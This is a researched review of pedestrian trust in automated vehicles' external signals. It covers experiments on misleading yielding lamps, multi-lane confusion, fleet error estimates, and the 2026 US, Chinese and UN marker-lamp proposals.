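In *External Human–Machine Interfaces Can Be Misleading*, Kaleefathullah, Merat and colleagues (2020) tested whether people come to rely on an eHMI by letting them get used to a reliable one and then making it fail. Sixty students and university staff in Leeds walked across a simulated single-lane road as a car approached at 30 mph (48 km/h). When the car yielded, a thick white light band usually pulsed, which the researchers had brightened because people in pilot tests sometimes overlooked it. The band came on one second before the car began to brake for half of the participants, and one second after for the other half. The consent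 form explained that a lit band meant the car was yielding, while a car with a dark band might or might not yield.

After 36 trials without an error, the band lit up on a car 38 metres away that kept going at full speed. Of the 53 people in the analysis, 19 (36%) were on the road when the car passed, some far enough out to be hit. Others had started walking but stepped back in time. In the earlier trials where the car didn't yield and the band was dark, the same people had been on the road in only four of 636 cases.

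Participants had seen the band light up correctly 18 times in the main trials, far too few to show that a signal is right 999 times in 1,000, the reliability the pedestrian needed in the crossing game with illustrative losses. The car's motion could also have warned the late-signal group. In their normal trials, the car had already slowed to about 40 km/h or less when the band lit up, but this time it was still travelling at 48 km/h. Even so, nine of the 25 in this group were on the road, almost the same share as in the early-signal group (ten of 28).

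The simulator may have made people bolder than they would be on a street. The researchers excluded seven participants because they repeatedly walked in front of cars that weren't yielding, even without a signal. But the comparison with the earlier trials suggests that general recklessness probably doesn't explain why the 19 people were on the road.

Holländer, Wintersberger and Butz's *Overtrust in External Cues of Automated Vehicles* (2019) reports an earlier virtual-reality experiment with a different result. Eighteen people each faced 12 cars, which showed a green walking figure if they were going to stop and a yellow hand if they weren't. For nine participants, the display was wrong in the ninth trial. Everyone did what the display indicated in the 207 trials where it was correct, but nobody stepped into the road in the nine where it was wrong.

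Only four or five of those nine people saw the dangerous error, in which a car showed a green figure but kept going. If 36% of pedestrians would step out in that situation, there would still be an 11% to 17% chance that none of four or five people would. The experiment is so small that it doesn't contradict the Leeds result. Its cars were also slower, at 30 km/h, and participants had seen only eight correct displays before the error.

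### Whether trust recovers

In both experiments, trust fell sharply after a failure and quickly recovered. In Holländer and colleagues' experiment, ratings fell in the ninth trial and recovered in the tenth. Seven of the nine people who had seen the error later said the car had behaved as expected. The evidence that the error damaged trust is the sudden drop, since the group that saw the error gave higher average ratings over all 12 trials than the group that didn't.

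In Leeds, average trust fell to around 2 on a scale from 1 to 10 when the signal failed, and rose as soon as it worked again. But over the next 12 trials, the early-signal group's trust stayed significantly lower than before the failure. The late-signal group's smaller decline just missed statistical significance. Both groups also entered the road later than they had before the failure.

After those 12 trials, the band failed again. This time nobody in the early-signal group was on the road when the car passed, compared with five of the 25 people in the late-signal group. Kaleefathullah and colleagues had expected an early signal to encourage more misuse. They suggest that it gives people time to check that the car is braking and still benefit from the signal. This is plausible, but the difference depends on five people, so the experiment needs repeating.

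Repeated errors may do more lasting damage. Hensch, Kreißig and colleagues (2022), in *The Effect of eHMI Malfunctions on Younger and Elderly Pedestrians’ Trust*, showed 36 people videos of a car approaching in a car park at 15 km/h. On a seven-point scale, average trust rose from 4.75 to 5.32 after 18 trials with correct signals. It then fell to 4.04, below the starting level, after another 18 trials, six of which had wrong signals. The researchers didn't measure trust again after a further run of correct signals, so it may have recovered later.

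The 17 participants aged 65 or over trusted the eHMI more than younger participants did (5.17 compared with 4.29). Their ratings of its usefulness also fell less after the errors. This is a concern because older pedestrians are more likely to suffer severe injuries if a car hits them.

### A rare error in a large fleet

Six errors in 18 encounters would be intolerable on a street, and a company would aim for far fewer. But a large fleet can turn a rare error into a daily event. The following numbers are illustrative, not measurements:

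- The fleet has 1,000,000 encounters a day in which a car signals that it is yielding.
- The signal is wrong once in 10,000 of these encounters, meaning that the car isn't yielding.
- When the signal is lit, 10% of pedestrians step out without checking the car's motion.

The expected number of people who step in front of a car that isn't yielding is

1,000,000 × 1/10,000 × 0.10 = 10 a day

Not all of them would be hit, since the car might make an emergency stop or the pedestrian might step back. The table shows how the daily number changes with the error rate and the share of people who don't check.

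| Share who step out without checking | Wrong once in 10,000 | Wrong once in 100,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 36%, borrowed from the first failure in Leeds | 36 | 3.6 |
| 10% | 10 | 1 |
| 1% | 1 | 0.1 |

Designers can change the error rate most directly, through better sensing and a stricter trigger rule. They can also use the signal's timing and wording to influence the share of people who don't check, although in Leeds timing made no difference at the first failure. The number of encounters depends mainly on how many cars the company runs and where. A display that lights up only when needed could reduce how many of those encounters involve a signal, but not the total.

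More reliable signals may also lead more people to stop checking, because they would get little practice at dealing with wrong ones. Someone who meets ten signalling cars a day would see a wrong signal about once in 1,000 days, or nearly three years. Practice seems to have helped the early-signal group in Leeds, but their second failure came only 13 trials after the first. Reducing errors would usually still be worthwhile. If errors became ten times rarer and the share of people who didn't check rose from 10% to 36%, the number of unchecked wrong signals would fall from 10 to 3.6 a day.

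The calculation leaves out the people the signal protects. If the signal prevented one equally dangerous misjudgement in every 100,000 encounters, that would offset all ten misjudgements in the main example. Measuring such a benefit would take far more encounters than any of these experiments included.

### Waiting until the car brakes

A designer can prevent the failure in Leeds by connecting the lamp to the brakes, so that it can light up only while the car is braking. The behaviour of the late-signal group doesn't count against this remedy, because Kaleefathullah and colleagues deliberately broke the link between the lamp and the brakes in the failure trials. They tested whether people used to a late lamp would notice that the car wasn't braking, not how people would respond to a lamp connected to the brakes.

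A lamp connected to the brakes can still mislead pedestrians, because the car may be slowing for someone else or may stop braking after the lamp lights up. The lamp should therefore light up only when the car is braking and its planning software has set it to yield to someone at that spot.

Delaying the signal also reduces the time it saves. In the earlier example of a car braking from 40 km/h, a lamp that lit up as braking started saved the pedestrian one second. A half-second delay would halve that saving, and a full-second delay would eliminate it. People who are slower to recognise braking would still gain something, and in Leeds even the late signal got people onto the road sooner than no signal. But the early signal saved more time, so a company loses a real benefit if it doesn't signal before braking.

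A lamp that lights up as soon as the car starts braking seems a reasonable compromise for a car approaching at speed. It can still save some time, and the pedestrian can check the message against the car's motion almost immediately.

### When the signal and the motion disagree

A signal that contradicts the car's motion can also make people wait unnecessarily. In Holländer and colleagues' experiment, some participants saw a yellow hand on a car that was stopping. They stayed on the pavement even after it had stopped and told the researchers that the hand was the reason. On Dey and colleagues' test track, by contrast, people relied on the car's motion when it conflicted with the light band. People may usually follow the more cautious of the two cues, which would explain both results. The 19 people on the road in Leeds may have acted on the lamp before they noticed the car's motion.

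Hensch and colleagues tested two kinds of contradiction between a car's light signal and its movement. In one, a sweeping light indicated that the pedestrian could cross an empty parking space, but the car drove straight past the space. In the other, a steady light showed only that the car was driving itself, but the car began turning into the space. The first kind put nobody in danger because the car never entered the pedestrian's path. Participants gave one rating after seeing both kinds, so we can't tell which contributed more to the drop in trust.

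A correct warning can also become unreliable when pedestrians ignore it and the car stops for them. In *Effects of Pedestrian Behavior, Time Pressure, and Repeated Exposure on Crossing Decisions*, Colley, Bajrovic and Rukzio (2022) had 18 people cross in virtual reality in front of automated cars travelling at 50 km/h. Every car signalled that it wouldn't yield, but it made an emergency stop if someone stepped in front of it. Over three rounds, trust rose and people crossed faster. The participants knew about the emergency brakes and faced no real danger, but they were learning to ignore a warning that would matter when a car was too close to stop. Showing the warning more reliably wouldn't solve this, because the warning turned out to be wrong each time the car stopped for a pedestrian.

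### The car in the next lane

On a street with several lanes, a signal can be correct and still lead someone in front of another car. Ye, Li and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Are eHMIs always helpful?* with 45 people aged 20 to 28, who wore eye-tracking virtual-reality headsets. Two streams of automated cars approached at 14.4 km/h in neighbouring lanes, and in each trial only the cars in one lane yielded. The cars in each lane either had no display or showed an instruction ("Walk" or "Stop") or a vehicle-state message ("Braking" or "Driving").

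With no displays, people waited an average of 11.7 seconds before crossing. When only the near lane had a display, the average fell to 8.9 seconds with a vehicle-state message and 7.6 seconds with an instruction. When both lanes had displays, average waits rose to between 13.4 and 15.0 seconds, depending on the combination of messages, and people rated these crossings as more mentally demanding. The longest waits came with vehicle-state messages in both lanes, even though "Braking" on one car and "Driving" on another don't contradict each other as "Walk" and "Stop" do.

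Ye and colleagues classed people as misled if they spent unusually little time both looking at the non-yielding cars and waiting for them. They set the thresholds using trials in which the yielding cars had no display. By this measure, a signal in the near lane misled people about the far lane in 22.5% of the cases they coded. Instructions misled people more often than vehicle-state messages did. The measure detects haste rather than collisions. A useful signal also shortens looking and waiting, but haste is risky when the cars aren't yielding.

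This supports describing the vehicle instead of telling people to walk, although participants found the instructions more useful and satisfying. People spent 34% of their car-watching time on the far lane when only that lane's cars showed vehicle-state messages, 27% when only that lane's cars showed instructions, and 17% when no cars had displays. The researchers call this extra attention distraction. Someone about to cross both lanes has good reason to look at the far one, but they may read a message there when they should be watching the nearer car.

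A vehicle-state message therefore reduces the next-lane problem but doesn't remove it. In Colley and colleagues' experiment with bystanders and crossing cyclists, only human-driven cars used the far lane, so the results can't show what happens when cars in both lanes display messages.

### Misread messages and a common standard

Words and numbers can be misread even when they seem self-explanatory. In *Uncertainty on Display*, Luo, Yu and colleagues (2025) tested a car that showed "Pedestrian Detected" and a percentage for how confident it was that the pedestrian intended to cross. Nobody explained the display to the 26 participants beforehand. Seven understood the number as confidence or certainty and six as detection accuracy, but four thought it was the battery level. A car with a low battery may still stop, so these four would have drawn the wrong conclusion from a correct number.

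A missing or changing message can also cause confusion. In *Enhancing Autonomous Vehicle-Pedestrian Interaction in Shared Spaces* (2025), pedestrians often thought a car without an eHMI was faulty when it slowed to let them pass. They generally had more trust in cars that projected their intended path onto the ground, but that trust dipped when a car changed what it was doing, because they struggled to interpret the new projection quickly. Some expected this to get easier with practice.

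A common standard would make that practice more useful, since people could apply what they learned from one company's cars to another's. Holländer and colleagues recommend one because it could reduce mental overload and help prevent misunderstandings. Tran and colleagues find that research is converging on simple visual signals of intention, which provides some basis for agreement, but they also note that binding standards are rare.

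A standard that specifies only a lamp's appearance could lead pedestrians to trust some self-driving vehicles too much. Someone who learns to rely on a cyan pulse from a very reliable fleet would probably trust the same signal from a less reliable one. The standard would also need to cover what triggers the lamp and how often it may be wrong. Even then, the lamp wouldn't show which of several pedestrians a message is for.

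### When the lamp is dark

A car could switch off its yielding lamp whenever its software can't confidently predict what the car will do. A pedestrian who sees a dark lamp can't tell whether the car will drive on, hasn't detected them, has a broken lamp or never had one. In Leeds, people entered the road later when a yielding car's light band was dark than when it was lit. This kind of failure makes pedestrians wait longer, which is safer than prompting them to cross too soon.

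Going blank is much riskier for a display that warns people not to cross, because they may take the lack of a warning as permission to cross. The selective display tested by Sun and colleagues carries this risk because it stays blank whenever its software determines that a warning is unnecessary.

Luo and colleagues describe a design by Faas and colleagues that reduces the ambiguity by using one signal to show that the car is driving itself and another to show that it is yielding. A pedestrian who sees only the first signal knows that the car has an eHMI but isn't signalling that it will yield. People would have to learn that a missing yielding signal can mean a malfunction or misjudgement.

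The alternative is to display the uncertainty, as the car with the percentage did. It showed either 90% or 20%, always stopped, and then projected a zebra crossing. People felt safer with the higher number, but some said they would wait for 100%. It is also unclear what a pedestrian should do when a stopped car projects a crossing and displays 20%. An unlit lamp at least doesn't invite them to cross. Neither approach helps when the software assigns high confidence to a wrong result.

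### Teaching pedestrians to check

Kaleefathullah et al. and Holländer et al. both recommend public education. Both teams explained what their signals meant before the trials began, and their experiments suggest that this isn't enough. Pedestrians would also need to know that a signal can be wrong or meant for someone else, and that they should look for braking before they step out.

The early-signal group seems to have learned this lesson from the failure in Leeds, as none of them were on the road the second time. A simulator could safely give people the same experience, but it would be hard to reach everyone who crosses a street, and nobody has shown that the caution lasts for months. Children may need the most help. Colley, Bajrovic and Rukzio cite a study by Deb and colleagues in which children relied entirely on the eHMI.

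## What vehicles in service use and what the rules allow

Pedestrians can learn to check a signal only if they encounter it regularly, and so far few vehicles carry one. Tran and colleagues compared the research on eHMIs with 29 carmakers' concepts for passenger cars and ten deployments. They report that researchers and designers explore a wide range of ideas, companies deploy a few of them, and regulators permit fewer still. For example, crossings projected onto the road appeared in several concepts but in none of the deployments they describe.

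### What companies have fitted

Waymo has changed its external signals several times. In 2020 it introduced a roof dome with LEDs that displayed an identifier to help riders find their car. By 2023 the dome also showed yellow and green symbols to warn that a pedestrian was crossing or that someone was getting in or out. Another message told cyclists that a door was about to open, and the cars could play audio alerts for emergency crews. In 2025 Waymo added reversing beeps, which the law required. Tran and colleagues also mention a high-pitched melody that helps riders with low vision locate their car.

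Waymo thus began by helping passengers find their taxi. Its warning symbol for a crossing pedestrian can instead help other drivers. A driver behind a stopped Waymo, or in the next lane, may not see why it has stopped and may try to pass it. If that driver sees and understands the symbol, the pedestrian is safer in the far lane, where a message from the Waymo to the pedestrian could do harm.

Zoox, Amazon's driverless-taxi company, uses coloured lights and ordinary indicators. Mercedes-Benz put turquoise marker lamps on cars running Drive Pilot, its Level 3 system, in California and Nevada between 2023 and 2025, according to Potter, in *Feds Wants Robotaxis To Use Cyan Lights To Signal Self-Driving Mode*. The lamps showed only that the system was driving.

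In China, Baidu and Pony.ai rely mainly on their vehicles' motion to communicate, and Tran and colleagues found no public record of either company deploying an eHMI widely. A third company, WeRide, uses a conventional horn, in keeping with local driving habits. Using the horn this way would be unusual in Leeds, Munich or Athens, where Lee and colleagues recorded no driver sounding one.

Some earlier vehicles communicated more. The shuttle maker Navya and the American start-up Drive.ai experimented with text, symbols and emoji, sometimes with sounds. Pavement delivery robots still vary widely. Coco's have lights, flags and operating sounds so that people notice them, while Kiwibot and Serve Robotics have given theirs eyes or other expressive features, which are less dangerous to misread on a robot the size of a suitcase than on a car.

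### How lighting law narrows the choice

Regulations may prevent a company from fitting the eHMI that did best in an experiment. The federal lighting standards in the United States and Canada, both numbered 108, restrict the colours, positions, brightness and activation patterns of a vehicle's exterior lamps. Regulators wrote them for vehicles with drivers, but Tran and colleagues point out that they also apply to automated ones. The American manual on road signs and signals also limits eHMIs indirectly, because a lamp on a car should not be confused with a sign that controls traffic.

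Elsewhere, many countries apply regulations agreed through the UN Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE). UN Regulation No. 149 allows only white symbols in projections but does not specify their shape, so the colour rule alone would not prevent a vehicle from projecting a white zebra crossing onto the road.

UN lighting experts have also been discussing a clause in Regulation No. 48, which governs how lamps are installed. The clause would prohibit any lamp or function the regulation doesn't list. Driving Vision News (2025) reports that OICA, the international association of carmakers, proposed several exceptions and that the discussion would continue. Under such a clause, countries would have to agree on a definition of any new kind of lamp for signaling that a vehicle is yielding before a company could use it.

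Other amendments would adapt familiar lamps to automated driving. GlobalAutoRegs, a website that tracks vehicle regulations, summarises a proposal that would let an ADS control headlamps, indicators and hazard lights. It would also allow indicators to project a pattern onto the road, but only an amber chevron flashing in time with the lamp, and only at certain speeds and in certain gears. This would give pedestrians in a shared space some of the information about turning that the CityMobil2 respondents wanted. But UNECE's *Lighting and Light-signalling* (2026), the report of a session in April, records that the experts postponed a decision on projected indicators and noted concerns from representatives of vulnerable road users.

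Some carmakers in China have used small blue lights to show that driver assistance is on, even though the national standard, GB 4785, lists only white, yellow and red as colours for exterior lamps. The assistance was often Level 2, where the driver must still watch the road. According to TechNode's *China reportedly moves to bar blue ADAS lights on newly certified vehicle* (2026), testing agencies were to reject new models with the blue lights, starting with the industry ministry's 410th batch of applications. The reported bar, from July 2026, did not cover cars already on the road, and the authorities were still considering what to do about those.

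Blue lights on Level 2 cars could mislead people, which was a better reason to bar them than blue's absence from the list of permitted colours. A pedestrian who sees the light may think the car is driving itself and needs no human to watch for them. If the driver makes the same mistake, nobody is watching the road properly.

Guidance from standards bodies has less force. ISO/PAS 23735:2025 gives design parameters for visual signals on cars, trucks and buses that only an ADS drives, on sites ranging from city streets to ports and pits. Manufacturers can use it where the law leaves them a choice. The document assumes that the unique design of these vehicles will make it clear that they are self-driving, which is what marker lamps are meant to show. That assumption is reasonable for a shuttle with no steering wheel, but not for cars that either a person or an ADS can drive, which the guidance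 doesn't cover.

### Three proposals for marker lamps

All three recent proposals concern the ADS marker lamp.

**United States.** On 23 October 2026 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road safety agency, proposed permitting cyan marker lamps. The proposal would also remove some requirements that make sense only for vehicles with manual controls, such as certain rules on how a driver operates the indicators. NHTSA had already listed Standard No. 108 among the rules it planned to change for vehicles without manual controls.

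EconoTimes' *U.S. Draft Would Allow Cyan Lamps When Occupants Aren't Expected to Monitor* (2026) gives the main specifications, which draw on SAE's J3134 standard for these lamps. A vehicle could have four to eight lamps, one or two at each end and along each side. They would have to sit at least 15 inches (38 cm) above the ground, shine steadily, and switch on and off together. They could be lit only while the ADS is driving and nobody inside is expected to watch the road.

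Potter adds that a single front or rear lamp would have to be on the vehicle's centreline, and that a pair would have to be at the same height and evenly spaced. A manufacturer could not add further cyan lights along the body. It could leave the lamps out, because NHTSA decided it had too little information to require them. SlashGear's *The NHTSA Wants Custom Lights To Identify Driverless Cars* (2026) therefore describes the proposal as an "if equipped" standard. Comments were due by 25 November, and the agency has to consider them before it decides whether to issue a final rule.

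**China.** Three days before the American announcement, China's industry ministry published a draft revision of GB 4785. 新华网's *国标拟新增自动驾驶系统标志灯要求 L2及以下禁用* (2026), from the state news agency Xinhua, reports that the draft introduces a blue-green colour reserved for ADS marker lamps and forbids the lamps on vehicles without a system of Level 3 or above. On vehicles with such a system, all the lamps must turn on automatically when it takes over, stay on while it drives, and turn off when it stops driving. They must stay off while the car uses only its Level 2 functions.

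The draft seems to make the lamps optional at Level 3 and above, though reports of it differ slightly in wording. *智驾“小蓝灯”迎来国标！L3级及以上自动驾驶拟启用蓝绿色标志灯* (刘, 2026), an article in the newspaper National Business Daily, uses a Chinese phrase that combines "should" with "optionally fit". *Official Stance* (2026), from the car-industry news service Gasgoo, uses the English phrase "may optionally install". The standard would still be mandatory, and its ban on the lamps at Level 2 would apply to everyone.

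The Chinese draft also restricts other external signals, and these restrictions matter more to most eHMI designs than the marker lamp does. Lamps could not display text, except in luminous logos, and lit patterns could not form an expressive human face, an animal face or another human-like figure. These clauses would exclude the words that people in several experiments found clearest and the smiles they found harder to interpret. Signal lamps with variable brightness would have to brighten or dim as a whole rather than by switching parts of the lamp on and off, which may prevent designers from using one as a sweeping light band.

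The proposed standard might allow a wordless yielding light while the ADS is on, unless another part of the standard rules it out. According to 刘, one clause would bar a vehicle on a public road from lighting any undefined lamp while its ADS is off, but the article doesn't report the same restriction for when the ADS is on. The ministry is accepting comments until 19 December 2026 and has proposed that the standard take effect on 1 January 2028, with transition periods of up to 48 months for some clauses, such as those on headlamp adjustment.

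**United Nations.** The UN draft has been in preparation the longest. *Automated Driving Systems Marker Lamp (ADS ML)* (2024), by the international lighting experts' group GTB, set out the first technical specifications at a UN session in October 2024. At the same session, Japan reported two experiments on how people perceived the lamps in two layouts. A year later, Japan wanted the lamp regulation ready by mid-2026, when countries expected to finish the main UN regulation on automated driving. The lamp regulation is still a draft, although the main regulation now exists.

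GTB has changed its draft rules on whether self-driving vehicles must have marker lamps. *ADS marker lamps* (2026), a set of specifications from June, made front and rear lamps mandatory and made the rules for side lamps depend on the vehicle's length. A later draft with the same title, dated 7 September, applies the installation rules only if a vehicle has the lamps. It also includes tentative wording clarifying that countries may prohibit their use. A car with lamps that meet the UN specification could therefore have to keep them off after crossing a border.

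The June specifications gave the front lamps a brightness of 50 to 300 candela by day and 10 to 125 at night. Rear lamps had lower limits, at 20 to 120 candela by day and 4 to 42 at night. These are wide ranges. The light that reaches a pedestrian's eye falls with the square of the distance, so the faintest permitted front lamp at 40 metres would deliver as much light by day as the brightest one at

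40 × √(300/50) = 98 metres

Two cars could both comply and be very different to spot in sunshine.

| | United States, October 2026 | China, October 2026 | UN, September 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Must vehicles have the lamps? | No | No at Level 3 and above; forbidden below | No; countries might be free to ban them |
| Colour | Cyan | Blue-green | Blue-green |
| Position | Front, rear and both sides | Front, rear and sides | Front, rear and side types; roof mounting under discussion |
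| Switching | All together; off when someone must watch the road | Automatic; no manual control | Automatic |
| Stage | Comments closed on 25 November | Comments close on 19 December | Draft with open questions |

None of the current versions makes the lamps compulsory. In October 2026 the UN task force presented its draft to the lighting working party, where Japan urged countries to finish it without delay. GlobalAutoRegs reports that Japan also raised questions about the lamps' position, viewing angles and brightness, which vehicles should have them, and how they should work with indicators. Earlier that year the task force had discussed whether the lamps comply with the Vienna Convention, a road traffic treaty, according to UNECE's *Autonomous Vehicle Signalling Requirements* (2026).

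GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS marker lamps* (2026) summarises a proposal to let a marker lamp share its place with an indicator, provided that the marker goes out on the side where the indicator is flashing. A pedestrian crossing the side street the car is turning into might then see a flashing amber light but no blue-green lamp, and could conclude that a human is driving.

### Who is driving and who will yield

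A marker lamp shows that a car is driving itself, but not whether it will yield, because the lamp stays lit while the car approaches, brakes, waits and drives on. A pedestrian who already knows the car is automated, and thinks there is a 50% chance it will stop, has no reason to change that estimate on seeing the lamp. A pedestrian who learns from the lamp that the car is automated may change their estimate, but only because of what they believe about automated cars in general.

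The steady cyan band in Lau and colleagues' Braunschweig trial had almost the same meaning. Only the pulsing band, which signaled yielding, helped people start crossing sooner.

The American proposal would make that pulsing band harder to use, because a cyan marker lamp could not pulse and the company could not add a second cyan strip that did. The same restrictions would affect the light bands that Lee and colleagues tested in Leeds and Xu and colleagues tested in virtual reality. Companies that want a yielding signal would need another colour that doesn't already mean something on a vehicle. Reserving cyan for automation status is still sensible, as it prevents one colour from having two meanings, but much of the evidence on yielding signals comes from tests of cyan lights, which designers may no longer be able to use for that purpose.

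Because the lamps are optional, their absence is also hard to interpret. In a hypothetical city where an ADS drives 5% of the cars and half of those have marker lamps, 25 of every 1,000 cars show a lamp and 975 don't. Of those 975, 25 are automated, so a car without a lit lamp has a 2.6% chance of being automated. If the automated share rises to 30% and half of those cars still have lamps, the chance becomes 150 in 850, or about 18%. As automated cars become more common, the absence of a lit lamp becomes a less reliable sign that a person is driving, unless nearly all automated cars have lamps.

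### Whether to mark automated cars

Supporters of marking self-driving vehicles mostly want it for purposes other than helping pedestrians cross. According to the proposal summarized by GlobalAutoRegs, lamps would improve social acceptance, make traffic management and enforcement easier, and help emergency vehicles get through.

The enforcement argument for an external lamp is strongest at Level 3. A police officer who sees someone texting behind the wheel needs to know whether that person is supposed to be driving, and a lamp could show this without a roadside stop. Wang Yu, secretary general of a Chinese productivity association, expressed a similar view when 刘 interviewed him in August. He wants the lamp to mark a change in who is responsible for driving, and calls it a notice of responsibility rather than a display of what the car can do. By his reasoning, a Level 2 car should have no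 such lamp because the driver remains responsible.

Emergency crews have a similar need. A firefighter who wants a car to move might wave at the driver, and a lamp would show that there may not be one. It wouldn't show how to instruct the car, so audio alerts like Waymo's could be more useful.

At a UN session in October 2025, the chair and the experts from France, Japan and the European parts suppliers' association CLEPA supported lamps that the police and all road users, including pedestrians, could see from all sides. SAE (2025) also reported on its review of J3134 at the session.

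Carmakers are more sceptical. GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R48* summarises a position paper from 24 April 2026, which it lists as OICA's. According to the paper, the industry doesn't seek a mandate, and nobody has shown that marker lamps bring a net safety benefit in real traffic. The paper also warns that people might attack marked vehicles or steal their cargo. Its other concerns include cyberattacks, child safeguarding and "spoofing". Child safeguarding is presumably a concern because a lamp could point out a car carrying a child with no adult driver. In a case of spoofing, someone might, for example, fit a blue-green lamp to an ordinary car so that they can use a phone at the wheel.

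SlashGear reports industry support for the American lamps. This is compatible with OICA's position, because a company can welcome permission to fit a lamp and still oppose a requirement to fit one.

Critics also fear that people will step in front of a marked car because they expect it to stop. The crossing game gives a reason to take this seriously, and a lamp makes it easier to identify the cars that pedestrians can force to stop. Tran and colleagues describe a General Motors patent for a car that could respond to adversarial behaviour from people nearby with lights and sounds, then escalate to changing its route or notifying the authorities.

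There is little sign so far that marking alone changes pedestrians' behaviour much. "Self-driving" signs made no significant difference to the gaps people accepted in a small experiment by Rodríguez Palmeiro and colleagues, and people rarely tested the CityMobil2 shuttles. But nobody in either study had years to learn how far they could take advantage of the vehicles, so the worry that pedestrians will do so may prove right later.

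The effect of a lamp, good or bad, depends on how easily people can already recognise the vehicle as automated. A driverless taxi with a roof full of sensors and an empty front seat is easy to identify, so a lamp would expose it to little extra bullying and give pedestrians little new information. An automated truck is a harder case, because without a lamp thieves might assume that someone is in the cab. When a Level 3 car has a person behind the wheel, the police and other road users can't otherwise see whether the car is driving itself. The case for a lamp is strongest for these cars, and requiring it only on them would be easier to defend than requiring it on every automated vehicle.

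### What crash records can and can't show

A fleet's safety record alone can't show whether eHMIs prevent collisions, because it reflects the whole vehicle, including its sensors, software, speed and braking, and the streets where it operates. If Waymo's cars injure fewer pedestrians per kilometre than human drivers do, the roof dome may have helped or made no difference. It could even have misled a few people while better braking prevented many more injuries.

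Waymo and Baidu use different displays, but comparing the two companies doesn't isolate the effect of those displays, because their software, cities, traffic and pedestrians also differ. Comparing Waymo's record before and after it added symbols to the dome wouldn't help much either, because companies keep changing their driving software.

EconoTimes reports that NHTSA, the US regulator, has not quantified any safety benefit from marker lamps, and OICA, which represents carmakers, complains that nobody has demonstrated one. Nobody appears to have measured the effect of a yielding signal on injuries in a working fleet, either.

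A company could measure it by running otherwise identical cars in the same streets and switching the display on or off at random, for instance by day. The difficulty is that injuries are rare. Suppose the cars without a display injure a pedestrian once every 10 million kilometres, and the display multiplies that rate by r. For an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level, the group without a display needs about

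n = 7.84 × (1 + 1/r) / (ln r)²

injuries. The table shows the distance this implies.

| True effect of the display | Injuries in the group without it | Distance for each group |
|---|---|---|
| Halves injuries (r = 0.5) | 49 | 490 million km |
| Prevents one in five (r = 0.8) | 354 | 3.5 billion km |
| Prevents one in ten (r = 0.9) | 1,491 | 15 billion km |

The injury rate in this example is hypothetical, and a higher rate would shorten the distances proportionally. Even so, detecting a modest effect would require a very large fleet that did half of its driving with the display off.

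A company could detect a signal's effect sooner by counting near misses than by counting injuries. If the cars had to brake sharply for a pedestrian once every 10,000 kilometres, a one-fifth reduction would be detectable after about 3.5 million kilometres in each group. But a signal that encourages people to step out early might cause more sharp braking without causing more injuries, so the company would have to count injuries too.

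Individual crash reports could reveal a display's harm more easily than its benefit, because a collision that the display prevented leaves no report. If every report recorded what the display was showing and whether the pedestrian was facing it, investigators could look for people who were hit while a car was signalling that it would yield.
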